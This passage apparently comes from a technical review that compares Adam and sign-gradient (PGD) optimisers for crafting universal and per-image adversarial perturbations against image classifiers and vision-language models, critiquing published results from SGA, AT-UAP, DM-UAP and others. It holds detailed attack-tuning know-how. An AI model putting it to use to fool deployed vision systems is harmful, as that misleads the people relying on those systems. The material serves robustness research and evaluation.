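Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, give a formula for the average sign step when the noise is normal:

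average step = α · erf(√(B/2) · μ/σ)

The error function erf is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1. Quadrupling a small batch therefore roughly doubles the average sign step, until the batch is large enough for the sign to be almost always right. Plain gradient ascent has an average step of αμ at any batch size, so a larger batch only makes its path less noisy.

Clipping also affects where the pixel ends up. The table below uses σ = 10μ with μ positive, so the pixel should be at +ε. The last column gives its average position after many sign steps of ε/10, assuming the gradient's distribution stays the same.

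| Batch size | Sign is right | Average step | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.08α | 0.50ε |
| 25 | 69% | 0.38α | 0.92ε |
| 100 | 84% | 0.68α | 0.98ε |
| 400 | 98% | 0.95α | 1.00ε |

With single images, the pixel's value keeps fluctuating, and its average change is only half the allowed amount. Taking smaller steps raises this average because the value fluctuates over a shorter distance, but taking more steps of the same size doesn't. With steps of ε/100, the average change is 0.94ε, though the pixel needs about 1,250 steps to get from zero to the limit.

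Mummadi and colleagues' settings fit this trade-off. On CIFAR-10 they used batches of 16 images and 200 steps, and the step size fell from about 0.1ε to less than 0.001ε. On a subset of ImageNet they used batches of 10,000 and 20 steps, and the step size fell only from about 0.25ε to 0.16ε. The larger batches left much less noise to average out, so the ImageNet attack could keep taking large steps.

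### Stochastic gradient aggregation

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, argue that sign cancellation limits stochastic PGD. They illustrate it with two successive gradients at four pixel values:

(−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70) and (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01)

The two sign steps add up to (0, 2α, 2α, 0). The pixel values with the largest gradients don't move, because for each of them a gradient of 0.01 in the opposite direction produces an equal and opposite step. Taking the sign of the summed gradients instead would raise all four values. Liu and colleagues call this cancellation of steps "gradient vanishing", although the gradients remain large.

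They also measured the cosine similarity between successive batch gradients, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was low for small batches and rose with batch size. The average fooling ratio over five models also rose with batch size, but fell when the batches became very large.

Averaging alone would produce this rise in similarity. If the total variance of the gradient between images is 100 times the squared length of the mean gradient, the gradients of two independent batches of 10 have an expected similarity of about 0.09, and those of two batches of 250 about 0.71. So the measurement confirms that small batches are noisy, but doesn't show how much harm comes from taking the sign of the gradient.

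Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), collects many small-batch gradients before each sign step:

1. Draw a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of δ.
2. Draw a small batch from the 250 and compute its average gradient at the temporary copy.
3. Add that gradient to a running sum, and move the temporary copy by a sign step with clipping.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then discard the temporary copy.
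5. Move the original δ by one sign step, using the running sum, and clip it.

The small batches contain 1 image for AlexNet, which gives 500 inner steps, 2 for GoogLeNet, which gives 250, and 10 for VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet-152, which gives 100. Each inner step is 1/255 and the budget is 10/255, so the temporary copy can cross the whole ball several times before SGA discards it.

Liu and colleagues compared SGA with stochastic PGD using 500 training images. For each model, they computed a perturbation and measured its fooling ratio on that model using the ImageNet validation set.

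| Model | Stochastic PGD | SGA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.35% | 94.03% | 1.68 |
| GoogLeNet | 41.68% | 68.33% | 26.65 |
| VGG16 | 81.70% | 89.83% | 8.13 |
| VGG19 | 75.74% | 88.70% | 12.96 |
| ResNet-152 | 23.44% | 52.12% | 28.68 |
| Average | 62.98% | 78.60% | 15.62 |

With 10,000 training images and the same kind of loss, the average rose only from 92.8% to 95.3%, and SGA was very slightly behind on GoogLeNet. Zhang and colleagues later ran SGA's official code and found it sometimes weaker than stochastic PGD. With 500 images, SGA was ahead for every model used to compute the perturbation, but its lead ranged from 0.77 to 22.55 points.

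Sign cancellation between small batches can't directly explain why SGA did better, because stochastic PGD also used batches of 250 images and took the sign only after averaging the gradients over each batch. If SGA's temporary copy of δ never moved, SGA would sum gradients at δ over roughly the same 250 images and take almost the same step as stochastic PGD. The gain must come largely from computing gradients at points on the inner path that have already moved away from δ, or from the additional computation.

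SGA used each image twice per outer step on AlexNet and GoogLeNet and four times on the other three models. SGA and stochastic PGD both made 20 passes and the same number of updates to δ, so SGA computed two or four times as many image gradients, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues also chose SGA's inner batch size and number of inner steps separately for different models, while stochastic PGD kept the settings of Shafahi and colleagues.

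Liu and colleagues tested a variant on VGG16 to rule out the extra gradients as the cause. The variant runs the same inner loop as SGA but keeps the temporary copy as the new δ instead of discarding it. It computes the same number of gradients as SGA, but its average fooling ratio over the five models was clearly lower. Extra gradients are therefore not enough if the attacker uses them for consecutive sign steps with batches of ten.

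But this variant is stochastic PGD in a noisy setting, with batches of 10 and a fixed step of a tenth of the budget. The ablation doesn't include stochastic PGD with batches of 250 and four times as many passes, or with a step size that shrinks. Four of the five models in the average are transfer targets, so the result is weak evidence of white-box strength on VGG16. SGA is probably a real improvement when training images are scarce, but these experiments don't show how much of its lead would remain at equal computation. Liu and colleagues also compared a momentum version of SGA with an attack that uses Adam, but the two attacks differ in more than the optimiser.

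### Held-out images

The number of training images has a separate effect from the batch size. An attacker can more easily fit a perturbation to the peculiarities of a small set of images than to those of a large one. Mummadi and colleagues show that the highest average loss that shared perturbations can cause cannot rise as more images share each perturbation. A high loss on a small training set therefore partly reflects overfitting, and an attacker should measure a perturbation's strength on held-out images.

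In their comparison with the DeepFool-based method, Shafahi and colleagues also report accuracy on the training images. The perturbations worked somewhat better on the images used to compute them. On VGG16, the attack reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 23.1% on training images and from 70.9% to 22.5% on validation images. The attacked accuracies are similar, but the model was more accurate on clean training images, so the attack left 28% of the clean accuracy on training images and 32% on validation images. On InceptionV1, the figures were 22% and 28%.

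Studies disagree on how many images an attacker needs:

- *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) found that the DeepFool-based method improved steadily on three networks as its training set grew from 500 to 10,000 images.
- *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trained a network to produce perturbations for CIFAR-10. With 50 images, the attack fooled a ResNet-101 on 17.1% of validation images, and more images made it stronger.
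- *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that the size of the training set hardly mattered for attacks on a ResNet-50, even with only 100 images.
- *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reached a fooling ratio of 56% with 16 images and gained little from more. It computes the perturbation from the network's derivatives at a hidden layer, without maximising the averaged loss.

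Part of the disagreement may arise because a smaller training set means fewer updates when the number of passes is fixed. If the attacker fixes the number of updates instead, any remaining gap is better evidence of overfitting. The loss and the model also matter. When images are scarce, stochastic PGD weakens far more on ResNet-152 than on AlexNet.

The evidence on batch size is weaker. The generative attack on CIFAR-10 showed no significant difference between batches of 16 and 128. Liu and colleagues found that very large batches reduced the fooling ratio, but their plots show that larger batches also meant fewer sign steps. With 10,000 images and 20 passes, batches of 250 give 800 updates and batches of 5,000 give 40. A fair test of batch size would hold the number of updates fixed and then repeat the comparison with the number of image gradients fixed.

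### Flat solutions

Liu and colleagues explain the weakness of very large batches differently. They argue that noisy small batches help δ escape sharp maxima, where a small change to δ lowers the loss a lot, and reach flat ones. The averaged loss on held-out images differs slightly from that on the training images, so the same δ may no longer be at the maximum. The resulting drop in loss should be smaller if the maximum is flat. The argument is plausible, but their comparison of batch sizes measured fooling ratios, not sharpness.

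The idea that flat minima generalise better comes from research on training, where the evidence is disputed. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) cites a large body of work supporting the link, but calls the evidence for improved sharpness measures mixed. One objection is that rescaling a network's weights can change its measured sharpness without changing its outputs. This objection has less force for a perturbation, because pixel values have a fixed scale.

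More direct evidence comes from per-image attacks that transfer to other models. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the lowest loss in a small neighbourhood of the perturbed image, and penalising gradient norm (PGN) subtracts a penalty for large gradients nearby. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) takes the success of these two attacks as evidence that flatness and transfer are linked. This evidence is weak on its own, because both attacks also change the gradients used at every step, which could improve transfer for reasons unrelated to flatness.

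*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) offers stronger support. It proves that a flat solution improves transfer when the difference between the source and target models is controlled, and its attack transferred better with a sharpness penalty than without one. However, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) stresses that the loss must also stay high, because a region where the attack fails everywhere can be flat too.

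These results concern new models, whereas a white-box universal attack has to work on new images with the same model. They make it reasonable to try a flatness penalty on a universal perturbation, but they don't show that small batches find flatter perturbations or that Adam and sign PGD differ in this respect. Cattaneo and Shigida's theory predicts that Adam favours flat regions when β₁ is well below β₂, the usual choice, if batches are small, but when the two are closer together if batches are large. Their experiments trained language models, so an attacker who uses large batches would have to test the prediction on held-out images.

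## Comparisons on perturbations shared by many images

In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues compared Adam and sign PGD directly on a universal perturbation. Most later papers change the loss, the training images or the model along with the optimiser, so it takes some work to tell how much of a gain comes from the optimiser.

### Four optimisers on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues attacked a normally trained WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They ran every optimiser on 5,000 training images, with batches of 128 and a step size of 1. The model classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly.

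| Optimiser | Attacked accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 42.56% |
| Momentum ascent | 13.08% |
| Adam | 13.30% |
| Sign PGD | 13.79% |

Momentum ascent, Adam and sign PGD finished within 0.71 points of each other. The paper gives only one figure for each, which isn't enough to rank them. A stronger attack was probably possible, because another table in the paper reports 9.2% accuracy under a universal attack for a normally trained WideResNet with the same clean accuracy. That is almost four points below the best of the four optimisers, a much larger gap than between Adam and sign PGD.

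Plain gradient ascent did far worse, and its steps were probably too short. To move as fast as sign PGD, it would need a gradient that averages 1 in size across all 3,072 pixel values. Changing each value by one level could then add about 3,072 to the loss. Real gradients must be far smaller, because a loss of 10 already means that the model gives the correct class a probability below 0.005%.

The result for momentum ascent suggests the same. Momentum in its usual form adds up past gradients, so with a decay factor of 0.9 and a steady gradient, its steps become ten times as long as plain ascent's. It doesn't normalise the gradient, yet it gave the lowest accuracy of the four. Plain ascent might therefore have closed much of the gap with a larger step size. But momentum also averages out mini-batch noise, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of longer steps.

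Shafahi and colleagues conclude that Adam and sign PGD converge faster and are less sensitive to the step size. Their plot supports the claim about speed, but it covers only one step size, so it can't test the claim about sensitivity. Someone who had tried only plain ascent at this setting would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by nearly 30 points.

### Adam and sign updates in training a defence

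Shafahi and colleagues also trained models to resist universal perturbations. For each batch, they updated the model's weights to lower the loss and then updated a shared δ to raise it. They tried Adam and a sign step for δ, and tested the resulting models against universal attacks and a 20-step per-image sign attack.

| Update of δ during training | Clean accuracy | Under universal attack | Under per-image attack |
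|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 94.28% | 91.6% | 2.57% |
| Sign | 93.50% | 91.8% | 17.21% |

The two defences resist universal attacks almost equally well, but the one trained with sign updates resists per-image attacks much better. The step size may explain this better than the use of the sign. The sign update used a step equal to the whole budget, so a pixel of δ that starts at zero can only be −8, 0 or 8, and much of the pattern can change from one batch to the next. The model therefore trains against something close to a fresh one-step attack on each batch. If Adam took smaller steps, its δ would have changed more slowly and stayed closer to a single universal pattern.

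These figures compare two differently trained models, so we can't use them to judge which optimiser finds the stronger δ on a fixed model. They suggest that an update rule can be a good choice for training a defence even if it doesn't produce the stronger attack.

### Perturbations that survive transformations

*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) compared five optimisers under an L2 bound. Xu and Singh wanted a δ that still works after someone rotates, shifts or rescales it before adding it to an image, as might happen to a sticker on a camera lens. They computed δ from 2,000 ImageNet images on Inception-v3, with at most five passes.

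Their score, unlike a fooling ratio, is the share of 738 randomly transformed copies of δ that still changed the label on more than 60% of the test images.

| Optimiser | Share of transformed copies that still work |
|---|---|
| Momentum ascent | 63.1% |
| Adagrad | 62.3% |
| Adamax | 60.1% |
| Adam | 59.7% |
| RMSprop | 58.3% |

The differences Xu and Singh report between optimisers are too small to support a ranking, although they conclude that momentum ascent is best. The best and worst optimisers differ by 4.8 points, while the score had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across ten perturbations they computed with momentum ascent in this setting.

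The 60% threshold makes the score unstable. The copies made with momentum ascent had an average fooling ratio of 64.8%, just above the threshold, so a small change in strength can move many of them across it. For the paper's own method, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% lowered the score from 86.4% to 59.2%.

The optimisers may also have been tuned unequally. Xu and Singh describe the four alternatives as standard PyTorch optimisers and mention no search over step sizes. Momentum ascent was already one of their main baselines, so it may have had better settings.

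The ranking fits the geometry of the L2 ball, since momentum ascent is the only one of the five methods that doesn't scale each coordinate separately. But the experiment is too noisy to confirm that this caused the difference.

The comparison doesn't include sign PGD, but Xu and Singh's method uses sign steps. It repeats them on each batch until δ remains effective under enough transformations. When limited to the same running time as momentum ascent, it scored 72.0% against 63.1%. With five times as many iterations, momentum ascent still scored only about 65%. This is some evidence that sign steps can work well under an L2 bound, although the gain may come from repeating the steps on each batch.

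### How Adam became common

Universal attacks use Adam in large part because earlier work did. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced an attack that later papers call DF-UAP, and they justified using Adam and mini-batches by citing earlier work that had used both to craft perturbations without training data. That work trained a generator network to produce the perturbations, so Adam updated the network's weights, not the pixels of δ.

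DF-UAP uses Adam with a step size of 0.005 and a budget of 10/255, so a typical step is about an eighth of the budget, close to the tenth that is usual for stochastic PGD. DF-UAP runs for 1,000 steps with batches of 32.

As printed, however, the algorithm doesn't clip δ. After every step it rescales the whole pattern so that its largest value equals the budget:

δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖∞

Suppose the budget is 10, two pixels are both at +10, and Adam moves one of them by +1.3 and leaves the other alone. Clipping would return both to 10. Rescaling divides both by 1.13, so the pixel that didn't move falls to 8.8. If this continues, a pixel settles where the shrinkage balances its average Adam update u:

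δᵢ = ε · uᵢ/u_max

u_max is the largest update of any pixel, so a pixel whose average update is half the largest ends at half the budget, even if its gradient clearly points towards the limit. With clipping, it would eventually reach the limit. If the code follows the printed algorithm, DF-UAP isn't quite projected Adam and may leave part of the budget unused.

The 2020 paper tests different losses while keeping Adam fixed. In an attack towards one chosen class, three losses based on the model's output scores gave fooling ratios that differed by 1.2 points on ResNet-152 and 4.5 points on VGG19. A comparison that changes both the loss and the optimiser can therefore be off by several points.

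In 2022, Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, introduced AT-UAP. They chose Adam because it is easy to use and because others, including the DF-UAP paper, had used it for universal perturbations. AT-UAP makes the problem harder for δ before each update:

1. It alters each image in the batch with ten small steps that make the model more confident in the correct label. The images can change more as the run goes on.
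2. It computes the gradient of the loss on the altered images with δ added.
3. It updates δ with Adam and clips it.

A δ that overcomes these strengthened images is meant to rely less on weak features that happen to work on the training set. AT-UAP also uses a loss based on the correct label's output score and adds a term that rewards similar outputs across perturbed images. Li and colleagues found that, in a version without real images, this term alone raised the average fooling ratio from 86.68% to 87.95%.

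### Sign PGD with momentum against AT-UAP

Liu and colleagues compared AT-UAP on ImageNet with stochastic PGD, both without momentum and with momentum (decay factor 0.9). In the table, white-box means the fooling ratio on the model used to compute δ, and transfer means the average fooling ratio on the other four models.

| Source model | White-box, stochastic PGD | White-box, with momentum | White-box, AT-UAP | Transfer, with momentum | Transfer, AT-UAP |
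|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.97% | 96.95% | 97.01% | 48.5% | 50.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.70% | 92.20% | 90.82% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.45% | 97.43% | 97.51% | 57.0% | 59.5% |
| VGG19 | 92.94% | 96.36% | 97.56% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.75% | 92.83% | 91.52% | 65.9% | 67.3% |
| Average | 92.76% | 95.15% | 94.88% | 58.6% | 60.4% |

The most informative comparison here is between stochastic PGD with and without momentum, because Liu and colleagues ran both themselves. Momentum raised the white-box fooling ratio on every model, by 1.0 to 4.0 points, and raised average transfer by about 2.5 points. An Adam attack's lead over plain stochastic PGD may therefore come partly from momentum.

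AT-UAP has no clear white-box advantage over sign PGD with momentum. It is ahead on three models, two of them by less than a tenth of a point, and behind on the other two by about 1.3 points each. It transfers slightly better from every source model, but the altered images and different loss are at least as likely as Adam to explain this.

The AT-UAP figures come from the original AT-UAP paper, so the settings may differ. Zhang and colleagues published their own AT-UAP results in the 2025 paper that introduced DM-UAP, and some were much lower. For a δ computed on VGG16, the average over all five models was 61.18%, compared with 67.08% in Liu and colleagues' table. With the 2025 figures, sign PGD with momentum has a higher average than AT-UAP for three of the five source models.

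Even the stochastic PGD baseline varies this much between papers. With AlexNet as the source model, it averaged 56.38% in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 61.50% in the 2025 paper. With GoogLeNet, Liu and colleagues' figure was the higher one, at 68.56% against 62.79%. Both papers used the same budget and 10,000 training images. These differences of five or six points between versions of the same attack are larger than AT-UAP's lead in transfer, so comparing numbers from different papers can't settle which optimiser is better.

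### DM-UAP

DM-UAP extends AT-UAP by changing the model as well as the images. For each batch, it adjusts the weights for ten steps to lower the loss on clean images, then adjusts the images for ten steps to lower it further. It then updates δ with Adam against this temporary model and clips the result. It restores the original weights before the next batch, and allows larger changes to weights and images with each pass.

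The 2025 paper's stated reason for choosing Adam is that it adapts its steps to a changing objective, and the objective for δ changes as the model and images change. This is a reasonable argument for Adam's momentum but a weaker one for its scaling. With 500 images, DM-UAP makes only 80 updates, and at the default decay rate Adam's average of squared gradients adapts very little in that time.

One experiment in the paper includes sign PGD with momentum. It computes δ on AlexNet and VGG16 together and averages the fooling ratio over six models, including those two. SGA collects many small-batch gradients before each sign step.

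| Attack | Optimiser for δ | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic PGD | sign | 37.22% | 67.31% |
| Stochastic PGD with momentum | sign of momentum | 54.34% | 69.11% |
| AT-UAP | Adam | 62.03% | 72.17% |
| SGA | sign | 65.77% | 74.18% |
| SGA with momentum | sign of momentum | 65.03% | 73.89% |
| DM-UAP | Adam | 70.14% | 76.88% |

Adding momentum to stochastic PGD closes 69% of the gap to AT-UAP with 500 images, and 37% of a much smaller gap with 10,000. Adam's scaling, the altered images and the loss could each account for part of the remaining gap. SGA uses sign steps and beats AT-UAP at both dataset sizes, so an attack doesn't need Adam to do well with few images.

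Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations on ViT-B, a vision transformer, and tested them on five convolutional networks. The average fooling ratio was 40.53% for stochastic PGD, 45.51% for SGA, 48.62% for AT-UAP and 54.58% for DM-UAP. The order was the same for three other transformers. AT-UAP and DM-UAP use Adam, while stochastic PGD and SGA use sign steps, so this is the paper's best evidence for Adam. But neither sign attack used momentum in this test, and both Adam attacks also altered the images.

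In the paper's ablation, one version of DM-UAP leaves out the changes to the model and the images, which presumably reduces it to Adam with clipping on the ordinary averaged loss. Comparing this version with stochastic PGD with momentum on the same 500 images would have nearly isolated the effect of the optimiser, but the paper compares it only with other versions of DM-UAP. In those comparisons, adjusting the model first and the images second consistently improves the attack. These inner steps therefore contribute to DM-UAP's lead over stochastic PGD, and Adam can't account for all of it.

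Because of its extra steps, DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes on VGG16, compared with 28 minutes for stochastic PGD. In the time DM-UAP took, stochastic PGD could have made about 100 passes over the images instead of 20.

### The highest white-box results

The best published results for sign-step attacks and Adam-based attacks are almost the same when training images are plentiful. The table gives the average white-box fooling ratio on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet-152 with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

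| Attack | Optimiser for δ | Average fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic PGD | sign | 92.76% |
| DF-UAP | Adam | 92.89% |
| AT-UAP | Adam | 94.88% |
| Stochastic PGD with momentum | sign of momentum | 95.15% |
| DM-UAP | Adam | 95.92% |
| SGA with momentum | sign of momentum | 95.93% |

The 2025 paper reports that DM-UAP leads SGA by about one point, but it compares against SGA without momentum, which averaged 94.98%. Liu and colleagues had already reached 95.93% by adding momentum to SGA. DM-UAP and SGA with momentum are also close when transfer is included, averaging 70.6% and 70.3% over all five source models and all five test models.

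These numbers come from different papers, and the DF-UAP paper counts misclassified images instead of changed labels, so they aren't enough to conclude that the optimisers are equally strong. But there is no sign in them of a large white-box advantage for Adam. Published evidence favours the Adam-based attacks more strongly when the attacker has few images or wants δ to transfer from a transformer.

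### Current practice

Researchers still use both optimisers. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, used sign PGD to attack models that match images with captions, adding δ to the image and changing one word of the text. They kept sign PGD rather than adopting Adam, but before taking the sign they added two terms to the current gradient: a gradient carried over from earlier steps and an average of gradients from a few trial steps ahead.

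They computed δ on a version of CLIP and tested it on six other models. For finding an image's caption, the average attack success rate was 49.6% without their momentum method, 56.8% with ordinary momentum and 60.7% with the trial steps included. Ordinary momentum helped on all six models. The trial steps take more computation (looking two steps ahead took 553 seconds instead of 229), so a longer run without them might achieve some of the last gain.

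The white-box figures in that ablation are less reliable. Reported success falls from 91.41% to 35.71% when ordinary momentum is added, which is hard to believe given that transfer improved. The full method's success rate is 99.05% in the same column but 90.55% in the main results.

This study has no Adam version. The DM-UAP paper uses both optimisers but never swaps one for the other within the same attack. So neither of these recent papers directly updates Shafahi and colleagues' 2018 comparison. Both papers, along with Liu and colleagues' work, do support using sign PGD with momentum as the baseline. If a new Adam attack is shown to beat only plain stochastic PGD, that result doesn't establish that Adam was responsible.

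There is much less evidence for L2 attacks. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) says that its conclusions also hold for L2 attacks, but the remark concerns the DeepFool-based method, not the choice of optimiser. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations* lists both norms for the original DeepFool-based method but only L-infinity for later universal attacks such as SPM and DTA. Among the studies discussed here, only Xu and Singh compare optimisers under an L2 bound, and they leave out sign PGD and the normalised gradient. An attacker with an L2 budget therefore has to rely mainly on the geometric argument for normalised gradients, and should test the alternatives on the target model.

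## What per-image attacks add

Most of the evidence on Adam and sign steps comes from studies of attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. These studies cover more models than studies of universal perturbations do, but their results conflict on which optimiser is stronger.

### Solution quality and speed

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam in their search for the smallest successful perturbation. All three found perturbations of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster, though Carlini and Wagner give no figures for this comparison. Their main experiments ran Adam for 10,000 iterations at each setting. A run that long gives a slower optimiser time to catch up, so the three could reach equal quality by the end and still differ greatly after 100 steps.

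The loss function mattered more than the optimiser. With Adam throughout, the best of seven losses produced perturbations three times as good as those from the worst, cross-entropy.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, also preferred Adam for its speed. Their attack stays inside an L-infinity ball and uses a margin loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score of any other class. Gowal and colleagues cite this paper to support their view that Adam gives the most consistent results. But Uesato and colleagues chose Adam over the plain gradient and report no test against sign steps. Plain gradient ascent depends heavily on the gradient's scale, so outperforming it is weak evidence that Adam would also outperform sign PGD.

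Their more useful test measures how many errors a gradient attack misses by comparing it with SPSA, which estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at random and measuring the loss. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 47% under the gradient attack and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images. This suggests that a better optimiser for the same loss would have found few more errors on that model.

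### The case for Adam

Gowal and colleagues found that Adam was less sensitive to the step size and gave the most consistent results across models. They also found that the usual sign attack, with cross-entropy loss and a fixed step of about ε/10, was suboptimal on every model and dataset they had tested over a year. That finding applies to the combination, so the loss or the fixed step could be the cause.

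Their published figures don't show which of these causes is responsible either. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, a published sign attack with 1,000 steps left 56.53% accuracy. Their tuned attack left 54.05% with the same number of gradient computations, divided into 20 starts of 50 steps. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the tuned attack left 45.18%, almost the same as the published 45.21%. The tuning was a grid search that included sign steps as well as Adam, so the gain on the first model isn't necessarily due to Adam.

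Sign steps were more efficient on some models, such as those with sigmoid activations. A sigmoid flattens for large inputs, so gradients can shrink by orders of magnitude during an attack. If a pixel's gradient is 1 for ten steps and then 0.01 for fifty, Adam with default decay rates moves the pixel by only about 3% of α on the last step, because its average of squared gradients still includes the early large values. Sign PGD still moves it by the full α. This may explain the exception, although Gowal and colleagues don't test it.

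Qin and colleagues make the strongest claim for Adam, writing that it consistently gave a stronger attack than the sign of the gradient. In their results on 12 defended CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 0.9 to 4.0 points lower under the Adam attack than under the sign attack. But the sign attack took 20 steps, while the Adam attack took 200 steps from each of 20 random starts and followed a tuned schedule. With as much computation, the sign attack might have done as well.

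### Forty-eight comparisons that favour sign steps

Xie and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of sign steps and Adam. They attacked three defended CIFAR-10 models and three defended ImageNet models with eight attacks that differ mainly in their loss, running each for 100 iterations with both methods. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Sign steps left lower accuracy than Adam in all 48 pairs, so Adam made every attack weaker. The paper concludes only that Adam doesn't significantly improve the attacks.

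The table below gives accuracy under three of the eight attacks. PMA, the method the paper proposes, maximises one part of its loss for 25 steps and the full loss for the other 75.

| Model | Cross-entropy: Adam | Cross-entropy: sign | Margin: Adam | Margin: sign | PMA: Adam | PMA: sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, first defence | 72.26% | 70.65% | 69.65% | 68.62% | 71.90% | 67.72% |
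| WideResNet-28-10, second defence | 71.72% | 70.31% | 69.22% | 68.22% | 71.46% | 67.33% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 75.14% | 73.98% | 73.09% | 71.94% | 74.90% | 71.10% |
| ViT-B | 57.39% | 55.34% | 55.93% | 55.01% | 55.10% | 52.82% |
| Swin-B | 58.50% | 57.26% | 56.92% | 56.28% | 61.04% | 54.57% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 53.58% | 52.69% | 52.63% | 51.94% | 52.97% | 49.74% |

Sign steps led by 0.6 to 2.5 points in the six single-stage attacks and by 2.1 to 6.5 points in the two attacks with two stages.

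However, the Adam version also replaced projection with the tanh formula, using a step size of 0.05 in the unbounded variable w. Xie and colleagues report no search over step sizes for Adam. With this step size, the first step moves a pixel by only 0.05ε, and a pixel that starts at zero needs about 30 full steps in one direction to reach 0.9ε. The sign version of PMA starts with steps of 2ε, which can move any pixel from one limit to the other, and shrinks them over time.

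The slow steps may explain why Adam did so badly in the two-stage attacks. A pixel that moves the wrong way throughout the first 25 steps reaches about 0.85ε. Adam then needs 25 full steps to bring it back to zero and about 30 more to reach 0.9ε on the correct side, which takes most of the second stage. Sign PMA avoids this because its step size returns to 2ε when the second stage begins.

The results fit this explanation. PMA was stronger than the single-stage attack with the same loss on all six models when it used sign steps, but weaker on all six when it used Adam. With Adam, accuracy under attack on Swin-B rose from 55.98% to 61.04%. The experiment is good evidence against adding Adam and tanh to an attack designed for sign steps, but weak evidence against a tuned Adam with ordinary clipping.

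### Why the findings disagree

The two versions of Adam are very different. The first step is 3.2 times the budget in Qin and colleagues' version and 0.05 times the budget in Xie and colleagues' version. Qin and colleagues compared Adam, using large steps that shrank later, with sign PGD, using a fixed step of ε/10. In the PMA comparison, the sign attack had the large, shrinking steps. The optimiser with those steps won both times, so the step schedule could explain much of the disagreement.

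Differences in loss function can also hide the effect of the optimiser. On one CIFAR-10 defence in Xie and colleagues' main results, switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss while keeping sign steps lowered accuracy under attack from 74.96% to 69.52%. That 5.44-point drop is more than twice the largest gap between Adam and sign steps in a single-stage attack. The best loss depends on the model. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found that switching between losses during a run beat each single loss on all 25 models they tested.

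The attack's loss can change which defence looks better. Qin and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, which makes the loss closer to linear around each image. Ordinary training looked more robust under the sign attack (56.76% against 54.24%) and the long Adam attack (53.96% against 52.99%). The order reversed, to 48.79% against 51.13%, only when they attacked each wrong class separately. That attack also used Adam, so the reversal didn't come from the optimiser.

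Some defences make gradients misleading without removing the model's errors, which is known as gradient masking. Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from a linear approximation inside the ball. The departure was around 10 for models trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 for models trained against four or more. If the loss were exactly linear, a single sign step of size ε would find the best perturbation. On a jagged loss, the step size, momentum and starting point can change the result. A study of defences that mostly don't mask gradients should therefore find smaller differences between optimisers than a study that includes defences that do.

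Random restarts can also hide these differences, for example when an Adam attack with 20 starts is compared with a sign attack with one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts often help per-image attacks, especially on models trained for robustness. But when computation is limited, more restarts leave fewer steps for each. When Xie and colleagues split 100 iterations of PMA across five starts instead of using them all on one, the attack became weaker, and a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack rose from 67.72% to 68.18%.

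### Broader benchmarks and L2 bounds

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) tests 576 attacks, built by combining losses, optimisers, norms and other components. It uses seven datasets, three of them image datasets, and scores each attack by how close it stays to the best result across a range of budgets. Of 503 statistically significant comparisons between optimisers, Adam did better in 50%, SGD in 33% and the momentum method from Auto-PGD in 16%.

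Four optimisers make six pairs, and Adam is in only three of them. If the 503 comparisons cover all six pairs about equally, as seems likely from their number, Adam's 50% is close to the most it could win. A fixed ranking, with Adam first, SGD second and the momentum method third, would also produce the three shares.

In the L-infinity part of this result, however, the framework appears to take the sign of the gradient before passing it to the optimiser, so this part doesn't test ordinary Adam. Taking the sign first makes SGD the same as sign PGD. It also means that Adam receives only +1 and −1 (apart from exact zeros). Because the squares of these values are always 1, Adam's per-coordinate scaling disappears, and its update is α times an average of recent signs. Averaging shortens the steps for any pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign, which could help in runs of 1,000 iterations with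 a fixed step size.

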